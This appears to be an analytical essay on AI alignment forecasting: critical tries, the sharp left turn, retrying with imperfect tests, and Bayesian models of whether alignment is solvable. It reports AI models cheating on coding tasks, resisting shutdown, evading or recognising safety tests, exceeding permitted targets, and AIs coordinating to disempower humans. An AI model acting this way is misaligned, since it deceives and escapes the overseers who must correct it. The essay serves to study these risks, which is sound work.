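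### One critical try

In his list for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky says most of the danger lies in the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned.

He also thinks earlier practice will be a poor guide. Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to kill them, so its alignment must carry over to conditions in which nobody has tested it. Some problems may not appear until the AI is able to overpower people, because before that it has no real choice about whether to do so.

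The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, until a faulty command from Earth in 1982 misdirected its antenna and left no way to send a correction. A reader discussing Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses Viking to show how people can lose a system as soon as they can no longer correct it.

Critics have replied that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and from failures that kill nobody. Yudkowsky's defenders in that discussion say he never denied this, and that the question is whether researchers will learn *enough*. One of them gives the analogy of someone who asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent and is told that selling paintings brings in money.

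We also can't infer the odds of success from having only one try. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. People landed on the moon on the first attempt after learning what they needed in safer but similar conditions.

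Having only one try does remove the protection of retries. If each try has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that three independent tries all fail is 2.7%.

### Whether a critical try has to happen

Carlsmith ties the critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which an AI has if it could disempower all humans by trying. If an AI without this advantage misbehaves, people may still be able to respond. He distinguishes four situations in which AIs could have such an advantage.

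| Who could disempower humanity | What has to go wrong | Prospects for avoiding the situation, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Possible, and worth aiming for |
| Several AIs working together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because AIs that keep one another in check could join forces |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | All of them seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
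| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | They seek power one after another, and people fail to recover in between | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with one case before the next |

To avoid the first situation, people would have to keep power widely spread and keep improving their defences, so that the rest of the world could always stop any one AI. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender. People would then depend on the defenders not to join the attack or exploit a war or disaster that gave many AIs an opening at once.

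Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who expects developers to have many chances to learn from failure, gave Transformer three reasons why no new model will gain a decisive advantage: each one needs a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. These are good reasons to expect the next model to resemble the last, but weaker ones if that model can improve itself or copy itself widely.

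Another reader of *Irretrievability* treats a try as more of a "first" the less it resembles all the previous tries put together. On this view, gradual progress helps only if the important problems also appear gradually. Developers could survive many similar tries and still face a lethal one that was quite unlike the rest.

### Retrying with imperfect tests

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a plan for making repeated tries at aligning AIs about as capable as human experts. Developers train a model and check it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal processes and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. When tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model cheating on coding tasks, Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

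The plan warns that retrying also selects for models that can evade the tests. A simple model shows how serious this is. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt produces an aligned model, and *m* the chance that a misaligned model passes the tests. Aligned models always pass, and developers stop at the first model that does. The chance that this model is misaligned is:

> (1 − *a*)*m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*)

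If half of all attempts produce an aligned model and the tests miss 1% of misaligned ones, the risk is about 1%, and developers need about two attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the same tests leave a 50% risk, and developers need about 50 attempts. A pass after a long run of failures is therefore much less reassuring than an early one. The formula leaves out learning between attempts, which would raise *a*, and fixes that only hide the problem, which would raise *m*.

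As long as the tests work, this risk falls gradually as they miss fewer misaligned models. In the first example, tests that miss a tenth as many leave about a tenth of the risk. But if every misaligned model can fool the tests, *m* is 100% and the risk rises from 1% to 50%, however often developers retry. Anthropic expects the plan's assumptions to start failing for systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning.

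### Values that are nearly right

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that some single omissions from human values would destroy nearly all value, though not every one would. He compares this to dialing a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't reach someone similar to the person you meant to call. In one of his examples, a mind has almost every human value but doesn't dislike repetition, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience. In another, a mind keeps all the pleasant feelings people want but not the wish for them to be about anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries without making any.

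The damage comes from extreme optimisation. A planner told to fit as many homes as possible into a city, with no mention of parks, will eventually build on every park. A lazier planner with the same instructions might leave most of them alone.

Carlsmith accepts this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, but he doesn't think developers need an AI that optimises without limit. They can aim instead for *corrigibility*, a willingness to follow instructions and accept correction.

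Carlsmith compares refusing a bad action to recognising a photograph of a cat, which a program can do reliably even if its idea of cats is slightly odd. The oddness matters more when the program has to produce the most cat-like image possible, because that pushes the idea to its limit. Similarly, an AI might learn "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty only in strange cases, and still refuse to deceive people whenever it matters. He thinks the arguments that values are fragile haven't shown that corrigibility is fragile.

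The main difficulty, as he recognises, is that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may look for ways round its restrictions. Suppose an AI has 100 routes to power, and its restrictions block each one with 99% reliability, independently. The chance that they block every route is only 37%, compared with 95% if there were five routes. This supports his view that developers should limit what an AI can do as well as shape its goals.

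Yudkowsky himself now relies less on the fragility thesis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't emphasize the thesis much because current technology is too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but turn out very different elsewhere.

### The sharp left turn

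In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point when an AI begins to work well far outside the conditions of its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its alignment doesn't carry over to the new conditions.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it did so partly by giving them an appetite for food and sex. Once their descendants could understand reproduction, they invented contraception rather than adopting reproduction as their overriding goal.

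Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue the goals its operators describe, to let them remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more general and starts to resist shutdown, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

He expects abilities to carry over better because an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal can predict just as well, so nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones its developers want.

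The comparison with evolution has limits. Soares grants that people can foresee such problems and adjust the training, whereas natural selection couldn't. Carlsmith adds that selection couldn't direct human motives toward reproductive fitness because our ancestors lacked the concept, while language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but developers can at least try to train it to care about a concept it already has.

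Carlsmith also questions whether the leap has to be large. Developers could make an AI more capable while it has no opportunity to do harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* sets out the opposite claim, that alignment carries over *further* than capability. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will act autonomously rather than under supervision. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

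### How people could fail at an easy problem

Evan Hubinger doesn't expect people to fail if alignment only requires training away faults that are easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that they still might. Methods that worked on one model might fail on the next, and even if a little tinkering would fix the problem, the new model could pass its tests and escape before anyone did it. Or a developer might know how to align a superintelligence but skip the work because a rival was close behind.

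One reader objected that new problems are possible at any step but not necessarily likely, especially after several steps without any. This is a fair reply to the first scenario, but it doesn't address the second, which depends on how developers behave.

Suppose a method leaves a 1% risk when developers use it properly, but there is a 20% chance that they rush and skip it, which raises the risk to 80%. The total risk is about 17%. Making the method ten times safer lowers the total only to 16%, while halving the chance of rushing lowers it to 9%. A forecaster who saw the total barely move as methods improved might wrongly conclude that alignment had reached a limit.

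### Measuring how steep the change is

A curve can make "close to all-or-nothing" exact. Let *x* be the distance of alignment methods above the midpoint, the quality at which the risk of disaster is 50%. Let *s* be the steepness of the curve. Then:

> risk = 1 / (1 + exp(*s* × *x*))

Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Each unit of improvement divides the odds of disaster by *e*<sup>*s*</sup>, which is about 2.7 when *s* = 1 and 22,000 when *s* = 10.

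| Steepness *s* | Risk one unit below the midpoint | At the midpoint | One unit above | Two units above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 50% | 0.005% | Two in a billion |

The value of *s* depends on the unit. If *s* is 1 when a unit is one year's progress, it is 10 for the same curve when a unit is a decade's progress. A forecaster should therefore compare the width of the slope, which is the 4.4/*s* units over which the risk falls from 90% to 10%, with the range of places where they think methods might end up. The outcome is close to binary if the slope is much narrower than that range.

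For example, suppose methods are equally likely to end up anywhere from five units below the midpoint to five above. With *s* = 1, the final risk has a 44% chance of lying between 10% and 90%. With *s* = 10, the chance is only 4%, so a binary model would lose little accuracy.

In both cases, the overall probability of disaster is 50%, and one more unit of progress lowers it by about ten points. With the steep curve, that drop comes from a one in ten chance that the extra unit takes methods past the midpoint. So even then, partial progress is still worth having if nobody knows where the midpoint is. Ryan Greenblatt's remark that risk is very elastic to effort is therefore consistent with either curve.

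A sharp left turn can cause a sudden disaster even if the curve is gradual, because it changes *x* rather than *s*. With *s* = 1, methods five units above the midpoint leave a 0.7% risk. If a jump in capability makes the task so much harder that the same methods are now five units below the midpoint, the risk becomes 99.3%. Had the task become harder one unit at a time, the risk would have risen through 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%, and developers could have stopped, provided they could measure it.

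### Evidence about steepness

Yudkowsky's claim that only slightly more effort would reduce near-certain disaster to a 5% risk implies a steep curve. Reducing the risk from 99% to 5% divides the odds of disaster by about 1,900. If that takes half a unit of improvement, *s* is about 15. But the claim is a judgement, and he gives no measurements to support it.

Researchers could measure something similar in present systems. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on one set of situations and seeing how it behaves in others. Researchers could estimate *s* by repeating this with better and better alignment training. If one step of improvement cut serious misbehaviour in new situations from 50% of trials to 27%, *s* would be 1 per step. If it cut misbehaviour to 1%, *s* would be 4.6. Researchers could also deliberately make models misaligned, so that they have failures to study without waiting for natural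 ones.

Soares would not count good behaviour in present systems as much evidence, because he expects it whether or not a sharp left turn is coming. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a turn. He admits that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, and finds this inconvenient.

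Carlsmith objects that some people treat strange or hostile behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without treating its absence as evidence that alignment is easy. Both should count, though perhaps not equally. Suppose a forecaster thinks a sharp left turn is 50% likely, and that today's good behaviour would be 90% likely if a turn is coming and 95% likely if not. Seeing that behaviour lowers the probability of a turn only from 50% to 48.6%. A forecaster who makes a much larger update has to explain why good behaviour now would be surprising if a turn is coming.

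### A steep curve puts no lump on "never"

Soares and Yudkowsky both expect sudden failure, but neither thinks alignment is impossible. Soares calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

The curve shows why these views are compatible. Suppose *s* is so large that methods either fail almost certainly or work almost perfectly. A forecaster might still be unsure how much effort it takes to reach the midpoint, and spread their probability log-uniformly from 1 to 1,000 times the effort so far. They would then assign a one in three chance that ten times the effort is enough, a two in three chance that a hundred times is enough, and zero probability that the midpoint is unreachable.

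A gradual curve can equally go with a standard that nobody can ever meet. Suppose the risk has a floor of 2%:

> risk = 0.02 + 0.98 / (1 + exp(*s* × *x*))

With *s* = 1, every improvement helps a little, but no amount of improvement gets the risk below 1%. A forecaster who puts a 10% probability on such a floor has a point mass of at least 10% on "never" for the 1% standard, and the steepness of the curve does not justify that 10%.

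### Checking for a hidden cliff or lost information

Averaging in a graded model can obscure an abrupt change in risk. Suppose there are ten kinds of dangerous situation, and better training fixes them one at a time. The share left unfixed falls steadily from 100% to 0%. But an AI that searches for a weakness needs only one, so the risk from it could stay high until developers have fixed all ten.

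A forecaster should also suspect a cliff when the whole safety record comes from AIs that could not have done serious harm, when developers measure progress only with tests that they also use to guide training, or when a trend line extends beyond the results people can check. In each case, smooth progress so far may be weak evidence about whether alignment will hold where failure would do serious harm.

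A binary model discards information if AIs fail in ways that do limited damage and developers learn from those failures, or if better safeguards measurably reduce how often or how badly AIs fail. It also discards information when a forecaster knows that methods work on some systems but not others, yet reports a single probability that alignment is "solved".

The curve also quantifies the earlier comparison between a 50% standard and a 5% one. Take the example where methods could end up anywhere within five units of the midpoint. If *s* = 1, the probability that alignment is unsolvable is 50% at the first standard and 79% at the second. If *s* = 10, the probabilities are 50% and 53%. A forecaster whose answers for the two standards differ as much as they do at *s* = 1 needs a graded model.

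## Computing the update from failed effort

To update a binary model on failed effort, a forecaster needs two numbers: π, the prior probability that no method will ever meet the standard, and *S*(*E*), the chance that a solvable problem would still be open after a total effort of *E*. Bayes' rule combines them:

> P(never, given no success by effort *E*) = π / (π + (1 − π) × *S*(*E*))

The calculation is quicker with odds, because failure multiplies the odds against "never" by *S*(*E*). A prior of 10% means odds of 9 to 1 against. If a third of solvable problems would still be open now, the odds drop to 3 to 1, and the probability of "never" rises to 25%.

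### Looking for a letter in a desk

Any search for something that might not be there follows the same rule. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. After seven, only one drawer is left, so both chances are 33%.

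Of 61 students given problems of this kind, none got the numbers right, and only 12 realised that one chance falls while the other rises. In about two thirds of the answers, one of the probabilities stayed fixed. For example, the letter's chance of being in the desk stayed at 80% however many drawers were empty. A forecaster who has said "10% impossible" every year for a decade may be making the same mistake.

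Falk and colleagues then changed the story so that the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter was equally likely to be in any of the ten. The probabilities were the same as before, but a third of a new group solved this version. None of them could then solve an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus. The locked drawers can represent a point mass on "never". Nobody can open them, so as the other drawers turn out to be empty, the locked ones make up a growing share of the places where the letter might be.

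### How long a solvable problem stays open

For a research problem, *S*(*E*) has to come from a prior on how much effort success takes. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple one in 2014, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He treats a problem as having a fixed difficulty, so that people solve it completely once they have spent that amount and not at all before. If the difficulty is log-uniform between *x* and *y*, then:

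> chance of success before spending *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

His rough test for using this prior is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. Ana's earlier prior, which ran from 1 to 1,000 times the effort so far and set aside 10% for "never", just passes because each tenfold range gets exactly 30%. At *E* = 100, the effort has covered two of the three tenfold ranges, so *S* is 1/3.

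| Total effort without success | Probability of "never" | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds | Chance that one more unit of effort succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 10 | 14% | 43% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 75% | 0.3% |

In the second and third columns, long-run hope falls as short-run hope rises, as with the desk. But each "drawer" here is ten times as large as the one before, so with a constant budget, the chance of success in the coming year drops steeply over these rows. A forecaster can therefore reasonably become more hopeful about the next tenfold increase and less hopeful about next year.

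The size of the update depends largely on how hard we assume the problem is if it is solvable. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson applied the binary rule to building AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much research people had done each year and that nobody had built AGI. This person starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible.

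| Chance of success in the first year, if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible, after failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

The sooner a forecaster expects a solvable problem to be solved, the more failed effort raises their probability that it is unsolvable. Davidson considers the largest of these updates implausible, and takes that as a reason to reject a first-year chance of success as high as 1 in 10. The same check works for alignment. If a few years of failed research sharply raise a forecaster's probability that alignment will never be solved, they should suspect that they expected a solvable problem to be solved too quickly.

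### When "never" becomes certain because the range ends

Ana becomes certain of "never" at *E* = 1,000 only because her range ends there, which makes *S* zero.

Cotton-Barratt points out that a log-uniform prior can't stay flat for ever, because the total probability must be 100%, so someone has to choose where it stops. An alternative is a Pareto distribution, which thins out gradually and has no upper end. With that prior, *S*(*E*) is *E*<sup>−α</sup>, where α controls how fast the tail thins. He sees no obvious way to choose α except by generalising from a broad class of problems already solved. Such a class would leave out unsolved problems, which tend to be harder.

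The table keeps the 10% prior on "never" and changes only the rest.

| Prior on the effort a solvable problem takes | "Never" after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, ending at 1,000 | 14% | 25% | 100% |
| Log-uniform, ending at 10,000 | 13% | 18% | 31% |
| Log-uniform, ending at 1,000,000 | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Pareto with α = 0.2 | 15% | 22% | 31% |

After a tenfold effort, the choice hardly matters. After a thousandfold effort, it makes the difference between 18% and certainty.

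A check from medical statistics wouldn't help Ana, because her curve comes from her own assumptions and she would only be checking them against themselves. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* describes a method that estimates what share of the patients still well at the end of a study are uncured and could relapse. Under this method, a cure model is appropriate if that share is below 5% and the estimated cured fraction isn't negligible. For Ana, the corresponding share is the probability that alignment is solvable but not yet solved, which is 75% after a hundredfold effort. It falls below 5% at an effort of about 960, just before her range ends. If her range ended at a million instead, the share would still be 82% at an effort of 960.

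### When a search can miss what it is looking for

Cotton-Barratt says his update holds only if people would have recognised success. The search for Air France Flight 447 shows what happens when this condition fails.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ships listened for a month for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used this and other failed searches to map where the wreck might be. They divided the probability among 75,000 possible locations and multiplied each location's probability by the chance that the searchers would have missed a wreck there. They estimated that ships passing close enough had a 77% chance of detecting a beacon, so locations near the ships' tracks kept 23% of their probability before the researchers rescaled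 the total to 100%.

The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, but both beacons had apparently failed. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map assuming that neither was working, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of that map. Searchers found it in 2011, after one week. With hindsight, Stone and colleagues would have calculated the location and the state of the beacons together, so that the lack of a signal counted partly as evidence that the beacons had failed.

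They had done something similar for the almost six days after the crash when aircraft found no floating debris. This was so surprising that they assigned a 70% probability to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason.

Suppose a forecaster makes the same allowance for a hundredfold effort at alignment. There is a 70% chance that the effort could not have succeeded even if alignment is solvable, perhaps because everyone worked on systems too weak to show the real problem. The chance that a solvable problem is still open is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 80%. The failure therefore raises the probability of "never" only from 10% to 12%, while it raises the probability that the effort was ineffective from 70% to 85%.

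The allowance is easy to abuse, because someone who doesn't want to believe in "never" can always declare past effort ineffective. The 70% therefore needs evidence other than the failure itself, such as a record of what the researchers tried. Stone and colleagues also guarded against overestimating how effective a search was. They capped every sensor's detection rate at 90%, because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic.

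### One project, two readers

The binary rule uses only the fact that nobody has met the standard, while a graded model also uses how close people have come. The example prior from the discussion of standards shows the difference. It gives 20% to worlds where no method gets the risk below 50%, 50% to worlds where the lowest achievable risk is 5%, and 30% to worlds where it is 0.01%.

A research project might put in a hundred times the effort made so far and find no method that meets a 0.01% risk standard. Assessors might still estimate that the best method leaves a 5% risk.

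The binary reader, who chose the 0.01% standard, records a failure. Their prior for "never" is 70%, and a solvable problem had a one in three chance of still being open, so their posterior for "never" is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3/3), or 87.5%.

The graded reader asks how likely the 5% estimate was in each kind of world. If no method gets below 50%, the assessors must have made a serious mistake, which this reader thinks had a 2% chance. If the floor is 5%, the project had a 60% chance of reaching it by now. If the floor is 0.01%, the project had a 40% chance of getting this far and no further.

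| Lowest achievable risk | Prior | Chance of a 5% estimate | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 70.8% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 40% | 12% | 28.3% |

Dividing each product by their total, 42.4%, gives the last column. At the 0.01% standard, the graded reader's probability of "never" rises only from 70% to 72%. At the 5% standard, it falls from 20% to about 1%.

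The 40% is higher than the binary reader's one in three because the graded reader doesn't believe the range stops at 1,000. A range ending near 2,150 gives 40%. With that figure, the binary reader would have reached 85% instead of 87.5%, so the difference in range explains little of the gap between the two readers.

Most of the gap between the two readers comes from the worlds where nothing gets the risk below 50%. Both readers lower the odds that a 0.01% method exists relative to the odds of a 5% floor. But the binary reader keeps the full 20% on those worst worlds, because failure at the 0.01% standard was certain in them. The graded reader drops nearly all of it, because the 5% estimate was very unlikely in them.

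A binary failure can never lower the probability of "never", because *S*(*E*) is at most 1 and so the formula always gives π or more. The binary reader would update identically on a project that cut the risk from 90% to 5% and one that achieved nothing, until some project met the threshold for success.

This matters for decisions. Suppose the risk in the worst worlds is exactly 50% and developers always use the best method their world allows. The graded reader's overall probability of disaster has then fallen from 12.5% before the project to 4% now, while the binary reader has only become more pessimistic.

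### When progress stops

The project then spends ten times more, and the estimated risk stays at 5%. If 5% is the floor, the graded reader gives this result a 70% chance rather than 100%, because assessments vary. If a 0.01% method were possible, the reader would have expected some further progress, perhaps to 2% or 0.5%, and so gives no progress a 5% chance. In the worst worlds, the assessors must have made another independent mistake, which again had a 2% chance.

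At the 0.01% standard, the probability of "never" rises from 72% to 97%. The project's long failure to meet that standard alone barely changed the graded reader's estimate. The large update came from the plateau, because a plateau was fourteen times as likely with a floor at 5% as with one at 0.01%.

The graded reader can now be more pessimistic than a binary reader with a long range. A binary reader whose range ends at 2,150 is at 96%, and one whose range ends at a million is at only 82%. The original binary reader, whose range ended at 1,000, has reached 100%, but without good reason. The graded reader can be more pessimistic because it expected to see signs of progress along the way, while a binary reader with a long range can keep waiting for the one event that counts.

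That expectation assumes the curve is gradual. Suppose instead that a 0.01% method would come from a single insight, with no improvement beforehand, and that the range ends at a million. The chance of no progress during this tenfold increase is then 75% even if such a method exists. A plateau is about equally likely whether or not the method exists, and the probability of "never" at the 0.01% standard falls only from 72% to 70%. Someone who thinks alignment is all-or-nothing should therefore learn very little from a plateau.

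The overall probability of disaster rose only slightly, from 4% to 4.9%. The probability of "never" at the strict standard rose by 25 points only because the reader lost hope of reducing a 5% risk to almost nothing.

A flat stretch also has to follow a fall to be good evidence of a floor. The *Tutorial* illustrates this with a 7.3-year trial in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The curve of patients without a relapse or other bad outcome drops quickly at first, then more slowly, and stays flat for more than a year at the end. This pattern suggests that most of the patients who were going to relapse have done so. If the same data stop after one year, the curve is still dropping and there is no plateau. An estimated risk that stayed near 90% from the start would likewise be poor evidence for a floor at 90%, because researchers might not have found anything that worked yet.

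Even after measured risk has fallen, it can plateau because of the limits of the test. By the rule of thumb given earlier, sixty trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%. If assessors run sixty trials every year, they can never report anything better than "below 5%", even if the true risk has dropped to 0.01%. The plateau would then appear whether or not the risk had reached a floor, so the graded reader should not update on it. Before treating a plateau as a risk floor, a forecaster should check that the tests could have detected a lower risk, that spending really did increase, and that researchers tried substantially different methods.

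Early estimates of a floor deserve caution in any case. The *Tutorial* cites a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at two times. Cure models fitted to the earlier data sometimes gave estimates of average survival that differed considerably from the later estimates, in no predictable direction.

### Failure at one level of capability

A model based on capability requires the same care in specifying what has failed. Suppose a forecaster takes the earlier chances that the methods of 2035 would work at three levels of capability (95%, 60% and 25%) and uses them as the chances that the best methods anyone will ever find would work at those levels. Suppose also that a hundredfold effort then fails to produce a method for the highest level, and that it had a one in three chance of failing even if the problem was solvable.

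| Systems the method must work on | "Never" before | After failure at the highest level | After the same failure, if a method already works at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good human researcher | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Somewhat better than the best humans | 40% | 48% | 45% |
| Outclass all of humanity | 75% | 90% | 89% |

Failure at the highest level does not refute methods that work at lower levels. The small increases in the third column occur because the worlds where methods work at every level have become less probable, while the relative odds among the other worlds have not changed. If developers already have a method that meets the standard, as in the last column, failure at a higher level does not change that.

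Someone who reported only "alignment: 90% unsolvable" after this failure might persuade a government to give up on systems that people could align.

### Errors to check for

Some mistakes in the inputs are common enough to look for every time.

- Counting unfunded years as effort. Let one unit be a year of work by a funded field, with Ana's prior. Someone who counts 24 years of failure gets 17% for "never". If nobody funded the first 20 of those years, the effort is 4 units and the answer is 12%. Davidson ran his model with calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and the choice changed his central forecast for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% to 15%.
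- Using the same failure twice. Davidson insists that the starting weights must not already reflect the failure. If a forecaster moves from 10% to 25% because a hundredfold effort failed, then calls the 25% a prior and applies the formula to the same effort, they end up at 50%.
- Treating an unmeasured result as a failure. Anthropic chose not to report full results for its Claude Haiku 4.5 model on scenarios designed to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, as Simon Willison notes on his blog. The model often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in them to be representative. That leaves a gap in the record. If the gap was equally likely whether or not the model is safe, the forecaster's probabilities should stay where they were.
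- Treating repeated use of one test as independent evidence. The graded reader assumed that two separate mistakes would be necessary to produce two 5% estimates in the worst worlds. If the assessors used the same faulty test both times, the second estimate was almost bound to repeat the first.

### Tests that a system can recognise

The most serious error is to measure risk with tests that the system can tell apart from real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this is so hard to rule out. Any consistent difference between tests and ordinary use, such as how people phrase their requests, is enough for a system to behave differently, even if it doesn't know it is being tested. The cause might be a strategy or brittle training, and nobody can tell which from behaviour within the tests.

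This affects more than the most advanced models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

OpenAI tested whether models facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Only a reader who treats alignment as solvable to a degree can use this result. How much anyone should update on it depends on how likely the 0% would be if Astra were misaligned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests on Astra and found that the model frequently recognised them as tests. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour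 in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. This means that a good score on those tests was about as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the size of the problem. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other results. Such an experiment gives a forecaster some basis for choosing a likelihood between "the tests work" and "the tests are worthless", at least for that model.

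In the two-reader example, the graded reader gave the 5% estimate a 2% chance in the worst worlds. If a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well, that chance might be 60%, the same as in the middle worlds. The probability of "never" at the 5% standard would then rise from 20% to 22%, instead of falling to 1% as in the original calculation.

### How the answer varies with the likelihoods

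The table below repeats the graded reader's calculation with other likelihoods. Each set lists the likelihoods for worlds where the lowest achievable risk is 50% or more, 5% and 0.01%, in that order. The last column gives the overall probability of disaster, assuming that developers use the best possible method and that the risk in the worst worlds is exactly 50%.

| Evidence and assumptions | Likelihoods | "Never" at the 5% standard | "Never" at 1% or 0.01% | Probability of disaster |
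|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | None | 20% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Risk reaches 5%, original assumptions | 2%, 60%, 40% | 1% | 72% | 4% |
| Assessors are more often wrong | 20%, 60%, 40% | 9% | 74% | 8% |
| Dangerous systems recognise the tests | 60%, 60%, 40% | 22% | 78% | 14% |
| A 0.01% method would probably have arrived by now | 2%, 60%, 10% | 1% | 91% | 5% |
| A 0.01% method would probably take longer | 2%, 60%, 60% | 1% | 63% | 4% |
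| Original assumptions, then a plateau | 2%, 70%, 5% | Below 0.1% | 97% | 5% |
| Original assumptions, then a plateau that tells the reader little | 2%, 70%, 75% | Below 0.1% | 70% | 4% |
| Dangerous systems recognise the tests, then a plateau | 70%, 70%, 5% | 28% | 98% | 18% |

For the three plateau rows, the likelihoods shown are those of the plateau alone, applied after the first update.

Two forecasters who disagree about the 5% standard should look at the first likelihood, the chance that a dangerous system would produce a reassuring estimate. It accounts for nearly all the variation in that column and most of the variation in the probability of disaster. At the stricter standards, the last likelihood matters most, so forecasters should discuss how soon a nearly perfect method would become apparent if one existed. Better tests would help settle the first disagreement. The second depends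 on how research usually progresses, which no test of a current system can measure.

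## Applying the models to the record up to 2026

Nobody has yet built an AI system that outclasses people at everything, so no alignment method has been shown to keep one safe. A reader who treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, and requires that result before calling it solved, will count the whole history of alignment research as failure. A reader who treats alignment as a matter of degree can also use partial results, which provide much more evidence. But nearly all of that evidence comes from systems whose work people can still check, and the reader has to decide how much to infer from it about systems whose work people can't check.

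### How much effort has failed

For the binary reader, how much the failure counts as evidence depends on how much work has gone into alignment. An early-2026 estimate puts the total at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. It also puts alignment at about 10% done, or 20% without the laborious detail that usually comes near the end of such a project.

These numbers are rough. The effort figures come from language models. The estimator asked Claude and ChatGPT several times, got ranges that sometimes didn't overlap, and kept the lowest and highest values. The 10–20% figure is a gut feeling, as its author admits. It also isn't evidence against "never", because calling a job 10% done assumes that it can be finished.

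By the same rough method, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. If alignment takes as much work as rocketry did, researchers have done about 0.3% of that work, so a forecaster should expect them not to have succeeded yet.

The same estimate puts the field's growth at about 20% a year. If total effort has grown at that rate, it is now about 65% higher than in January 2024. A forecaster with Ana's prior at that date would have put 10% on "never" and spread the rest log-uniformly from 1 to 1,000 times the total effort up to then. On that prior, a solvable problem had a 93% chance of still being unsolved today, so nearly three years of failure raise the probability of "never" from 10% to only 10.7%. At the same growth rate, total effort won't reach ten times its January 2024 level until 2036.

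### MIRI's research and the Superalignment team

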